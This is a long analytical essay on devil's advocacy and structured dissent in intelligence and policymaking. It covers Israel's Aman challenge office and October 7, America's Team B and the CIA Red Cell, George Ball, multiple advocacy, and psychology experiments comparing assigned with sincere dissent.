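By 2023, most of Israel's political and military leaders had long believed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was deterred. They thought that after heavy losses in several rounds of fighting, it no longer wanted a large war.

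The office challenged this belief. Its head wrote two papers, dated 21 and 26 September, arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and Hamas's rival, the Palestinian Authority, was showing signs of recovery. He said the papers went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government. He made the same argument at Aman's annual strategic assessment on 26 September and to the chief of Aman the next day.

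These details come from The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a television report about a letter the officer wrote that December. He had an obvious interest in showing that he had spoken up, but he gave dates that others could check.

Later accounts have made the warning sound more exact than it was. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* describes it as a forecast of an attack on Israel that senior officials ignored. The officer's letter used the word "confrontation", which could have meant rocket fire or clashes at the fence, and the passages in The Times of Israel contain no date or reference to a mass invasion. "Ignored" is also too strong, because he argued his case in front of the chief of Aman. But there is no sign that anyone changed an estimate or an order because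 of it.

The army published its own inquiries on 27 February 2025. Lappin's *There was no focal point on Oct. 7* quotes an army official who said that over the years there had been "no systematic or significant effort" to challenge Israel's view of Hamas. This is consistent with the officer's letter, because a two-man office objecting four times in the last few weeks before the attack is not a systematic effort. According to The Jerusalem Post, intelligence sources thought the main failure was that Israel's leaders had not considered a mass invasion at all.

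In March 2022 Israeli intelligence obtained a Hamas invasion plan, known as "Walls of Jericho", that largely matched the October 2023 attack. A non-commissioned officer known as V., who worked in Unit 8200, Aman's electronic eavesdropping unit, followed Hamas's exercises and warned in an email that the plan no longer existed only on paper. A lieutenant colonel answered that it sounded "imaginary", according to IDA, an American research institute.

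The Jerusalem Post reports that the intelligence officer of the army's Gaza Division either kept her warnings from the top of Aman or passed them on in vague terms on 3 October. That day Unit 8200 gave the chief of Aman, Aharon Haliva, a 90-minute presentation that left them out. Somebody raised them with him afterwards, and accounts differ on whether he dismissed them or told the officer to look into them.

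V. had been warning of a Hamas invasion since 2022 but could not say when it would come. Others in Aman had warned of danger in April 2023, and when no attack came, the army treated the warning as a false alarm. During the war, Israel learned from captured documents and prisoners that Hamas had nearly invaded three times, in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023, so that warning was probably close to the truth.

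The office had an argument about why Hamas would fight, and V. had evidence of how it would do so. Together, the argument and the evidence would have made a stronger case than either did alone. But the officer's argument, as he recalled it, was about diplomacy, and the office had no authority over Unit 8200's work at the time.

An office that writes papers and attends weekly debates could do little on the night before the Hamas attack, when decisions had to be made within hours. Aman and the army's Southern Command received at least five warning signs that night, including the activation of dozens of SIM cards in Gaza. Officers explained away each one, mainly because similar things had happened before. The army's investigators thought that a single authority with the full picture would probably have raised the alert, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the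 Hamas invasion*.

The inquiry recommended a stronger office but did not treat it as a major solution. It put more weight on hiring analysts with broader educations, keeping specialists long enough to remember earlier versions of an enemy's plan, and giving one person sole responsibility for signs of a general war. Haliva's successor, Shlomi Binder, chose a reserve brigadier general, Moshe Schneid, to expand the office, which had been "small and almost powerless", according to The Jerusalem Post. The plan was to expand it to the size of a full brigade and give it wider authority.

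Eyal Zamir, who became the army's chief of staff in 2025, also appointed an outside panel to examine why the army had not acted on the "Walls of Jericho" reports, according to The Yeshiva World's *Israeli Intelligence Flagged*. The reports went back to 2018.

A larger office can follow more subjects and read more of the raw intelligence. Its size will not oblige anyone to answer it.

### Did the device fail, or did its readers?

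Israel created the office after a surprise attack, and it was in place when another occurred. This could mean that the office failed, or that no such office can work while the leaders it serves are free to ignore it.

The office's successes are weaker evidence of its value than they seem, because anyone who regularly argues against a consensus will sometimes be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the office writes three opposite papers a year and that the research division is wrong about one estimate in ten. Over thirty years the office would write 90 papers, and about nine would be right even if its staff chose their subjects at random. Former members could write at length about those nine. To show skill, the office would have to challenge estimates that are wrong more often than the rest, and nobody has published the full list of papers needed to check whether it does.

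The readers are easier to fault. The navy never answered the missile letter, and the research division did not answer the Egypt paper even though the 2008 procedure required it to. Only that procedure obliged anyone senior to respond to the office, and it had little effect because the division could ignore it without consequence.

Still, readers can reply to a paper without changing their minds. Aman's leaders gave the Lebanon papers a full hearing and rejected them. Blaming the readers for every failure would hide the office's own mistakes, such as its wrong assessment of the Syrian reactor.

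Requiring an answer would mainly force the analysts to expose their reasons. In the draft they never sent, the navy's researchers said that Iran would not give an advanced missile to a non-state group. Kashi could have replied that Iran had already given Hezbollah long-range rockets and attack drones. The navy might have remained unconvinced, but a commander reading the exchange would have seen how weak the reassurance was. The evidence therefore fits the second interpretation better, provided it is taken as a claim about what dissent needs, not a guarantee that dissent will then succeed.

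The office's defenders think that counting its correct calls is the wrong way to judge it. Sternberg and colleagues point out that if the office were reliably more accurate than the research division, Aman should replace the division with it. They think the office is valuable because competing interpretations make analysts more careful and leaders more aware that they might be wrong. A few successes would then justify its small cost. The Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog says that even mistaken dissent improves decisions.

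This may be true, but the defenders' own cases give it little support, since Sternberg and colleagues concede that the office had little ability to change estimates or policy. The claim is also convenient for an office that often fails to persuade, so it needs a test that could show it to be false.

Aman could run a trial of the office. Each year it could choose at random which estimates the office will challenge, and have the analysts write down their probabilities before and after the challenge. It could later compare both sets with what happened, using Brier scores, where lower is better.

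Suppose analysts are 90% sure Hamas will stay quiet, and a challenge lowers their confidence to 75%. If Hamas attacks, their score improves from 0.81 to 0.56. If it stays quiet, their score worsens from 0.01 to 0.06. Over many such estimates, the challenge will improve the average score only if forecasts made at 90% are wrong more than 17.5% of the time. The NATO officials in Friedman's survey were wrong far more often than that, so a challenge would help people like them a great deal. It would worsen the scores of underconfident analysts, like those in the Canadian study.

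This trial would miss one benefit the defenders claim. If analysts write more carefully because the office might challenge them, even the estimates not drawn for challenge will improve. To detect that, Aman would have to exempt whole teams from challenge for a time and compare them with the others. It had only nine such teams when Kuperwasser described them in 2007, so a clear answer could take years.

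## American challenge offices and red teams

The October 1973 war surprised American as well as Israeli intelligence. Two days before it began, the American agencies' joint warning report still rated major fighting as unlikely. William Colby had become Director of Central Intelligence about a month earlier, which put him in charge of the CIA and, nominally, the other agencies. Soon after this surprise, he told Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, that the agencies must somehow build in "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus".

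### The office that nobody built

In December 1973 Colby's staff took two proposals to the heads of the agencies: a forum where analysts from different agencies would question each other's fixed ideas, and a challenge mechanism outside the agencies. The covering memo included the bracketed remark "Everyone wants a challenge mechanism" and a prediction of a quarrel over the details.

In January 1974, without waiting for the details, General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for coordinating the agencies, had one of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of the government's China analysts. He then asked Colby how to make the role permanent. He suggested that the drafter of each major estimate appoint someone to look for loopholes in earlier papers on the subject. Where an estimate had passed unanimously year after year, he wanted an annex containing a dissent clearly labelled as artificial.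 By November the staff had tried a devil's advocate three times, once on a paper about Soviet détente policy.

A formal proposal followed that month. Its writers had interviewed current and former managers of analysis, believing that no scheme would work without them. The options ranged from a temporary challenger or a few consultants to a new office as big as the whole corps of national intelligence officers, the senior officials who oversee the government's formal estimates. A panel of "three or four very impressive and knowledgeable figures" fell in between.

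Most of the managers disliked the idea. Some said that a devil's advocate drifts towards extreme positions, partly because everyone, including him, knows he is playing a part. One national intelligence officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary argument that the agencies didn't believe, other than worry about it. Many papers were also due too soon for anyone to challenge them. The managers generally preferred colleagues and supervisors to criticize a draft early, while it could still change.

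The question about policymakers is a good one, and the Israeli office has never fully answered it. The preference for ordinary criticism is less convincing, because the agencies had relied on ordinary criticism before the October war. They had also just lost a better version of it when Colby himself abolished the system that included the Board of National Estimates. Until 1973 the board had reviewed every major estimate, and one or more of its members usually ended up acting as devil's advocate.

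According to the proposal, the options that managers found most acceptable were generally those least likely to have a real impact on analysts. A director who wants his managers' consent to a challenge mechanism will therefore tend to end up with a weak one.

Richard Shryock, who ran the office behind the proposal, told Colby's staff that a challenger should help analysts notice their own preconceptions and need not send dissents to policymakers. He wanted an outsider who did not share the experts' assumptions or read all the incoming intelligence. George Carver, who was in charge of the national intelligence officers, replied with a memo called "Devilish Advocacy". He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it would be rash to assume they always are. He thought the existing system would be enough if the people chairing meetings allowed a proper argument.

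In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, sent Colby a compromise. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or dangerous if wrong. He would follow the paper through drafting, collect other people's dissents and, in the most serious cases, help report on them in writing to Colby or the agency heads. But Carver, who was responsible for the estimates and had just argued against having a formal advocate, would decide when to appoint him.

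No surviving record shows that Colby made a decision. His managers' opposition probably mattered most. Congressional and press investigations of the CIA's domestic spying also took up much of his last year in the job. And the October war had embarrassed American intelligence without killing any American soldiers, so he was under less pressure to act than the generals who reformed Aman.

The idea kept coming back on a smaller scale. From 1977 a panel of three senior outsiders reviewed major intelligence papers, and in 1982 it suggested trying devil's advocacy on one or two subjects. In 1986 CIA analysts challenged the common view that an Iranian victory over Iraq would embolden Tehran, making the case that victory might moderate Iran's government and strengthen American ties with the Gulf states. Their challenge made a threat look smaller, whereas the best-known American challenge, ten years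 earlier, had made one look larger.

### Team B: choosing the critics

Every year the agencies wrote a National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of executives, retired officers and public figures who reviewed the agencies' work, believed the estimates understated the Soviet build-up. In August 1975 the board asked President Gerald Ford to let outsiders study the same secret data. Colby put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

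Three outside panels were known as B Teams, and the officials already drafting that year's estimate became Team A. Two panels dealt with technical questions about Soviet air defences and missile accuracy. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), these two panels had real give and take with Team A, and the outsiders clearly helped. People now use "Team B" to mean the third panel, which dealt with Soviet objectives.

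Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B. In *Team B*, a defence of the exercise in the magazine Commentary, Pipes (1986) insists that the CIA, not the advisory board, recruited the members. Bush chose Pipes on his staff's recommendation. Pipes took two names from a list the CIA gave him and proposed nine of his own, of which the agency accepted seven. An official note, CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), shows that he still hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, who later joined. But the Senate committee found that the advisory board also took an active part in the selection.

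Team B's members wrote openly in the introduction to their 1976 report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives*, that they had been "deliberately selected" because they took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies' consensus. One of them was Daniel Graham, the general who had tried out a devil's advocate on the China analysts.

The question given to Team B also favored a hawkish answer, because it asked whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimates suggested. Bush did not set up a fourth team to examine the case that Soviet aims were less ambitious and threatening. Pipes asked officials whether they wanted a judge or an advocate, and understood from the answer that he should argue as strongly as he could wherever he disagreed with the estimate.

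### What Team B concluded

Team B accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. The agencies had excellent data on Soviet weapons from satellites and intercepted signals, but could not infer from it what the weapons were for. American strategists thought of nuclear war as mutual suicide, and so saw nuclear weapons as useful only as a deterrent. Team B said the agencies had assumed that Soviet leaders agreed.

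Team B drew more on Soviet military writing and Soviet conduct abroad. Its members concluded that Soviet leaders sought worldwide dominance, believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and treated arms-control talks as another way to compete with the United States. They thought the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

Team B then applied this view to particular weapons. The agencies disagreed about whether the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, could reach the United States or was meant for targets in Europe and China. Team B pointed out that the bomber could refuel in the air. They also expected perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984 and thought these, together with another new strike aircraft, would be more than Moscow needed for targets nearer home.

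Team B's reasoning about submarines was stranger. The Soviet Union had spent heavily for about ten years on ways to find American missile submarines without using sound. American intelligence had not seen a working system, and the official estimators saw little chance of one in the next ten years. Team B found the absence of a system "difficult to understand" after so much spending, and suggested that the Soviet navy might already have deployed one. If a missing system is a reason to suspect a hidden one, no observation could have been reassuring. Team B added, more reasonably, that nobody could forecast Soviet success without a much fuller review, and that the probability was not zero.

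### How far the official estimate moved

The two teams met at CIA headquarters on 5 November 1976. The agency sent young analysts, some barely out of graduate school, to debate generals, ambassadors and professors. Pipes recalls that one question left Team A's lead speaker silent, with his mouth open. On 2 December both teams reported to the advisory board. Pipes listened in disbelief as Team A presented an estimate that he thought now agreed with his team on every essential point. The New York Times then reported that Team B had reversed the estimate completely. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence said that claim was incorrect.

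The wording of the estimates supports a view in between. CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff, quotes them at length. In 1974 the CIA's drafters doubted that Soviet leaders had firmly chosen between accepting parity and seeking clear superiority. In December 1976 they wrote that the Soviets hoped their nuclear forces would give them more freedom to act abroad, and were striving to be able to come out of a nuclear war in a better position than the United States. The military intelligence chiefs thought this too mild, and their dissent described a programmed Soviet effort to dominate the world. The State Department also dissented, because it found the text too alarming.

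The main text moved some way towards Team B, but a reader could still find three views side by side. Garthoff thinks new evidence explains most of the changes in the weapons forecasts, but he accepts that Team B made some of the CIA's language about Soviet aims more equivocal and encouraged the already hawkish Air Force. By March 1980 the main text again described approximate parity, despite the military agencies' objections.

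### What later evidence showed

Garthoff concludes that nearly all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. He had worked on the arms-control negotiations that several of its members opposed, so he was not a neutral judge, but many of Team B's claims were specific enough to check.

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 by early 1984 | There were 235. |
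| Finding submarines without sound | The Soviets may already have a working system. | The threat never appeared. |
| Mobile missiles | The SS-16 programme will continue, and the Soviets could turn shorter-range SS-20s into intercontinental missiles. | The Soviets deployed no SS-16s and converted no SS-20s. |
| Military spending | The civilian economy will not restrain strategic forces in the foreseeable future. | From 1976 military spending grew by only about 2% a year, and weapons purchases hardly grew at all. |
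| Civil defence | Nothing suggests the Soviets will miss their goal, which was to keep casualties below 10 million. | The CIA later estimated at least 40 million immediate casualties, even with cities evacuated and shelters in use. |

The official estimates also became too alarming. Garthoff reports that from 1978 to 1985 the number of Soviet warheads was below even the lowest official projection. The Los Angeles Times (1993) cited a finding by Congress's auditors that the United States had overestimated the number and effectiveness of Soviet air defences.

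The evidence doesn't support blaming Team B for all this. One of the most important errors was an overestimate of Soviet missile accuracy, which fed fears that a surprise attack could destroy America's land-based missiles. Garthoff traces the overestimate to missile tests in 1977 and 1978 that went better than analysts had expected, so the analysts would probably have made the same mistake without Team B.

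### The case for Team B

Team B's defenders can point to the agencies' poor record in the 1960s. Garthoff's own figures show that in 1964 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. In 1966 they forecast 800 to 1,200 by mid-1976, but the number was about 1,600. Senator Malcolm Wallop, in separate views printed with the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence report, said the estimates had been out of touch with reality for ten years in a row. He also objected that the committee had refused to decide which team was right about the Soviet Union, and he didn't see how anyone could judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it was accurate.

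Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members. He argued that the exercise was meant to find out why the estimates had been too low, so it was reasonable to pick people who had thought them too low. A similar exercise in 1962 might have picked people who had doubted the "missile gap", a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist. He added that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it biased.

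Some intelligence officials agreed with part of the criticism. A staff review, CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), found that Team B had "asserted, not documented" its account of Soviet aims, and rejected the suggestion that estimators had shaded their judgments to suit policy. But the reviewers upheld the charge of mirror-imaging. They thought that in the mid-1960s Soviet leaders had dropped the idea of relying on assured destruction, and that the agencies could have learned this by reading Soviet sources more carefully. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B identified still damage American assessments of adversaries.

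Team B was therefore a better critic than forecaster. It found a real weakness in the agencies' method, but it replaced their assumptions about Soviet motives with others it had not tested much better.

Moynihan's argument holds only if whoever appoints the panel knows in advance which way the estimates are wrong. After the errors of the 1960s, it was reasonable to suspect underestimation. But by 1976 the agencies were already correcting themselves, and had just raised their estimate of defence's share of the Soviet economy from 6–8% to 11–13%.

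A panel that looks for errors in only one direction can create a bias even if it never makes a mistake. Suppose the true figure is always 100, and the agencies estimate 80 half the time and 120 the other half. Their estimates average 100, which is correct. A panel of hawks raises every 80 to 100, but nobody asks it to check the overestimates, so the average rises to 110. Each correction made an estimate more accurate, but the estimates as a whole now lean towards alarm. A panel of doves that corrected only the overestimates would instead bring the average down to 90.

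In this way, a challenge can make assessments more hawkish when its members share one outlook. Team B's direct effect on the official estimate seems to have been small, and it faded within a few years. Its effect on politics was probably larger. Newspapers reported on the exercise just before Jimmy Carter, who wanted further arms control, became president. Senator Gary Hart called it "little more than a camouflage" for an effort to force a bleaker estimate. Moynihan, who approved of Team B, observed that in about a year its main idea had gone from heresy to respectability. The Soviet Union was deploying new missiles throughout that period, so it is hard to say how much of the change Team B caused.

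The Senate committee wanted to keep using outside critics, but on panels with a broad range of views. In 2005, after the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, a presidential commission similarly asked for contrarian groups "licensed to be troublesome". It warned that they should not take only harder lines, as Team B had done.

The committee also complained that both teams had written almost entirely about American and Soviet weapons and had ignored developments that neither superpower had started or could control. Competition between the teams gave the president a second opinion about his main enemy, but it did not lead anyone to look for other dangers.

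### The CIA's Red Cell

George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, created the Red Cell within two days of the 11 September 2001 attacks. He thought the surprise was partly a failure of imagination. According to The CyberWire's *The Red Cell*, he wanted people who would take their analysis "to a whole new zip code".

The Red Cell is a standing unit ordered to think unconventionally about the full range of subjects, whereas Team B had twelve weeks to attack one estimate from one side and then dissolved. The Red Cell began with terrorism, and Clement writes in a history of cooperation between the intelligence agencies that it later covered most regions and issues. Its staff are mainly CIA analysts, some on temporary tours, so most return to ordinary analysis afterwards.

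The Red Cell's first members were deliberately drawn from different backgrounds. A passage reposted on the blog Isegoria, which is not a strong source, describes junior and senior analysts, a CIA case officer and someone from the National Security Agency. None of them was a terrorism expert, and only one specialised in the Middle East. One early member recalled Tenet telling them that they weren't doing their job unless they annoyed senior analysts. Some senior analysts were annoyed, while others later admitted to envying the Red Cell's freedom.

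The Red Cell's papers are short, often about three pages, and are meant to provoke thought rather than give authoritative assessments. It can therefore publish without first persuading the analysts responsible for a subject. Its report number 107, dated a week before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, discussed how to exploit the possibility of Saddam Hussein going into exile. If the Red Cell numbered its reports in order from the start, it was writing about six a month.

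Both analysts and senior officials read these papers, which raises again the 1974 question of what a policymaker should do with an argument the agency doesn't endorse. The Red Cell responds by labeling its work speculative. The label keeps readers from mistaking an exercise for a finding, but it also makes the paper easy to set aside.

The Red Cell is also limited as a check on mistaken consensus because no rule requires it to examine the most important estimates. Its freedom to choose neglected subjects may help it find unfamiliar dangers, but it may still miss errors in those estimates. It had existed for about a year when the agencies completed their mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons.

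### The duty Congress created in 2004

After the September 11 attacks and the intelligence failure over Iraq, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the intelligence agencies. The act required the director to set up a process, and name a person or office, to ensure that agencies carry out "alternative analysis", also called "red-team analysis" in the act, of the information and conclusions in their products where appropriate.

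The law makes someone responsible for the task, which Colby's staff never managed to do. But it gives the agencies wide discretion over when a challenge is appropriate, and it does not require those who write an estimate to answer one. The director's 2007 analytic standards were similarly loose, calling for alternative analysis "where appropriate".

Agencies have mostly met the duty through their ordinary methods. Analysts learn structured techniques, such as listing their assumptions or comparing several hypotheses against the same evidence, and by 2023 several agencies had small groups of specialists to help them. This is close to what the managers of 1974 wanted, because it happens early and among colleagues. The Defense Intelligence Agency created a devil's-advocate post after 2001, military commands have made much more use of red teams, and Clement describes the Red Cell as still at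 work. In 2011, however, the agencies closed their formal system for strategic warning, which officials had once called the director's insurance against another Pearl Harbor.

No American office has what Colby had in mind, an automatic right to challenge a major estimate. The United States has more people trained to challenge analysis than Israel does, but they are spread across many agencies and usually do this work at their managers' invitation.

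### George Ball and the dissenter everyone expects

George Ball got his dissent to the president without a challenge office. As under secretary of state, the second most senior post in the State Department, he opposed sending American troops to fight in Vietnam. In October 1964 he wrote a 67-page memorandum that questioned the main assumptions of American policy. President Lyndon Johnson read it early the next year.

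On 21 July 1965 Johnson gave Ball a full hearing in front of his senior advisers. Ball said that the United States could not win a long war against guerrillas and should accept the consequences of withdrawing. Johnson worried that withdrawal would destroy American credibility. Ball answered that failing to beat guerrillas would damage it more. A week later Johnson announced that American forces in Vietnam would rise from 75,000 to 125,000, and by 1968 there were more than 500,000.

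James Thomson, who had worked on Asian policy in Johnson's White House, explained in 1968 how this could go on for so long. When Ball began expressing doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the government's devil's advocate on Vietnam. They invited him to speak from time to time, and he was satisfied to have spoken and they to have listened. George Reedy, Johnson's former press secretary, thought an official dissenter starts at a serious disadvantage, since everyone assumes he is arguing only because it is his job.

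That assumption was false in Ball's case, because he meant what he said. He later rejected the label of devil's advocate, but because of the label, his colleagues could enjoy his argument without giving it the weight of sincere dissent.

The political scientist Larry Berman argued, however, that Johnson had effectively made up his mind before the July meetings and used them to build agreement. If so, the label did less harm, because no form of dissent would have worked. Studying the war from the enemy's point of view did not stop the escalation either. At the request of Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, CIA analysts examined the war as the Vietnamese communists might see it, and concluded in 1966 that American plans were unlikely to break the communists' will.

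### Alexander George's alternative

In 1972, the political scientist Alexander George proposed a different remedy, which he called multiple advocacy. A president would make sure that officials who already disagreed could argue on roughly equal terms, rather than appoint someone to argue against the consensus.

George set three conditions:

1. No side has a great advantage in influence, expertise, information, analytical staff or skill in debate.
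2. The president, or someone acting for him, takes part in supervising the process.
3. There is enough time for a proper exchange of arguments.

A neutral official, whom George called the custodian, would make sure these conditions were met. If one side had too few analysts, the custodian would find more. If nobody was defending a serious option, he would bring in someone who believed in it.

By these standards, Ball was at a serious disadvantage. He had access to Johnson and argued very skillfully, but he had only a few helpers, while McNamara had the whole Pentagon to produce figures and plans. Under George's scheme, a custodian would have given Ball a staff to work out what a negotiated withdrawal would involve. Johnson would then have had two developed policies to compare, and Ball's critics could no longer have treated his view as a useful formality.

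Team B broke the same rule, but this time the challengers had the advantage. When the two sides debated on 5 November 1976, the outsiders had the reputations and the debating skill, and the agency's young analysts were outmatched. The Senate committee blamed the intelligence agencies for allowing the mismatch. Multiple advocacy would have required more evenly matched speakers and at least one outside panel that suspected the estimates were too alarming. Garthoff wrote that the 1976 exercise had really needed an imaginative "Team C".

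The scheme takes so much of very senior people's time that a government could use it for only a few decisions. It also needs a neutral custodian. The obvious candidate is the president's national security adviser, but he usually has strong views of his own, and George recognised that the roles of custodian and adviser would conflict. Even a fair contest may end as Ball's did, because a president can hear equally good cases for and against war and still choose war.

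Multiple advocacy also depends on somebody in government already holding each view worth hearing. The Pentagon, the State Department and the CIA will often disagree about a foreign rival without prompting. But when no department is responsible for a danger, nobody in the discussion will speak about it unless the custodian notices that the view is missing.

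## Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

American intelligence managers complained in 1974 that an assigned devil's advocate is artificial, because everyone knows he is playing a part. Psychologists and management researchers have tested this idea, mostly by giving small groups a problem and varying who disagrees and why. Groups often do better with an assigned critic than with none, but they usually do better still with someone who really disagrees.

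### An assigned critic against no critic

The early experiments came from business schools, where researchers wanted to know how executives should argue about strategy. They compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry. A devil's advocate criticises a plan and doesn't have to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, someone also presents a counterplan based on opposite assumptions, and the group debates both plans.

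Cosier, Ruble and Aplin (1978) had 108 business undergraduates each run a simulated shop for eight rounds, setting prices, product mix, advertising and promotions. After the second round, some students received an expert's plan, some received the plan with a critique, some received the plan with a counterplan, and some received nothing. In all three simulated markets, the students who read the critique made more profit than those who read the plan alone or the plan with a counterplan. In two of the three, they also made more than the students who received nothing.

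In another experiment by the same team, 84 MBA students made numerical predictions after receiving advice that either conflicted or agreed. They rated the conflicting advice as more helpful, but it made no significant difference to their accuracy. An intelligence office could similarly overestimate its worth if it relies on its readers' gratitude as proof.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had MBA students work on a business case in groups, rather than read criticism alone. Some groups used devil's advocacy, some used dialectical inquiry, and the rest talked until they agreed. Both kinds of structured argument produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry was the best of the three at bringing out assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together.

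In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers, and the structured groups again made better decisions. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) points to a possible reason. Groups that used either form of structured argument produced significantly better recommendations than their members had produced on average when working alone, but consensus groups did not.

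According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that individuals who faced a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who did not. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies over fifty years and found that experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case studies of real organisations favour dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students and the case studies used practising managers, so it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the people, the problems or the looser methods of the case studies.

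A business case has no single correct answer, so "better" in these studies often means that judges liked a recommendation more. Hidden-profile tasks avoid this problem. Researchers give some facts to the whole group and others to only one member each, and the group can find the best answer only by pooling them. Groups often fail because they spend their time on the facts that everyone already has.

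In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon used a mystery of this type and made one member of some groups a devil's advocate. Roberto (2012) reports that these groups did much better than groups without one. The researchers told the advocate to question assumptions and probe people's reasoning but did not require him to argue for a particular suspect, and these instructions may have mattered. In the Israeli office's terms, this was closer to peer review than to arguing the opposite. The researchers did not observe the advocates, so they could not say which of these habits made the difference.

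### The same words from someone who means them

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before she began testing them at Berkeley in 1998. She describes her two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first, four people sat at a partitioned table and discussed a personal-injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands that ran from $1–$75,000 to over $525,000. Nemeth knew from earlier trials that participants would favour a low figure, and all of them started below $150,000.

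Each participant saw preprogrammed messages that appeared to come from the others. In one version, everyone else agreed with her. In another, one member argued, apparently sincerely, for high compensation. In the last, he made exactly the same arguments, but she knew that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these and noted whether they were original and which side they favoured. People who had faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own, and considered both sides. People who had faced the devil's advocate produced more arguments for the position they already held than the first group did, and seemed to be convincing themselves that they had been right.

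This study is the main evidence that role-played dissent can strengthen the original view. It compares two kinds of dissenter, so it doesn't establish that a devil's advocate is worse than no dissenter. Since no figure for pain and suffering is correct, the participants who defended their own view may also have had a good one.

The obvious explanation is that people discount an argument when they can't tell whether the speaker believes it. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and one member, an accomplice of the experimenters, typed in dissenting comments from a script. The comments were the same in all four versions:

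- The dissenter simply disagreed.
- The experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and nobody knew her real opinion.
- The experimenter had asked her, and everyone knew she really agreed with the majority.
- The experimenter had asked her, and everyone knew she believed what she was arguing.

The participants then proposed as many solutions to the problem as they could. Those who had faced the unprompted dissenter proposed more solutions and more creative ones. The three versions of the devil's advocate did not differ significantly on any measure, even though the advocate in one version openly believed her case.

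Telling listeners that the advocate meant what she said made no measurable difference, which suggests that doubt about her sincerity was not the only problem. Nemeth suggests two other reasons. Someone who dissents without being asked shows courage, which listeners may take as a sign that the point is serious. Listeners may also argue differently with a person who is playing a part, since they can't hope to change her mind. Nemeth repeats the second point in an interview in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. She offered both explanations after the results, which don't directly support either, but they fit the case of George Ball, a sincere dissenter whose colleagues had cast him as a devil's advocate.

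The result also raises doubts about the Israeli office's shadow assessments, in which staff report what they really think. Analysts may discount even a sincere paper from an office that exists to disagree with them. But the experiment doesn't quite cover this case, because Nemeth's advocate was told to take one side, whereas the writer of a shadow assessment may end up agreeing with the analysts. If the office sometimes agrees, analysts have more reason to pay attention when it disagrees.

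### Putting people who disagree in the same room

Nemeth's dissenters followed scripts, whereas Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey used people's own opinions in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002). Their 201 participants were employees and managers from companies and public bodies. After finding out which option each person favoured, the researchers formed some groups of three who all agreed and others in which one member disagreed with the other two. Half of the experimental conditions also included a devil's advocate, so the researchers could compare real and assigned disagreement, separately and together.

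Groups tend to seek out information that supports the option they already prefer, and researchers measured how strongly each group did this. Real disagreement did more to prevent it than devil's advocacy did, partly because it made people less sure they were right, which gave them more reason to look at evidence against their view.

This experiment is probably the most useful one for an intelligence agency, because the participants had jobs and met as a group, and because searching for evidence is much of what analysts do. It also supports the simple reform of asking people what they think before deciding who should sit on a panel.

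An agency that skips this step will often get no dissent. If one analyst in five doubts the prevailing view and a manager picks three analysts at random, the chance that none is a doubter is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The manager could still appoint one of the three as devil's advocate, but the experiment suggests that finding a doubter would be better. The analysts should also give their views privately and in writing, before they learn what their colleagues or boss think.

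Real and assigned dissent may work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied escalation of commitment, the habit of putting more resources into a failing course of action. Groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. Some groups agreed at the start and others did not, and some had a devil's advocate. Escalation fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and an advocate.

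One explanation is that the advocate's role makes disagreement normal and so helps people with real doubts voice them, though the experiment did not test this. Major Y. used the devil's-advocate form in much this way for his paper on the Syrian reactor. Giving up is also not always the right response to a loss, and Greitemeyer and his co-authors discuss whether their groups' behaviour was rational.

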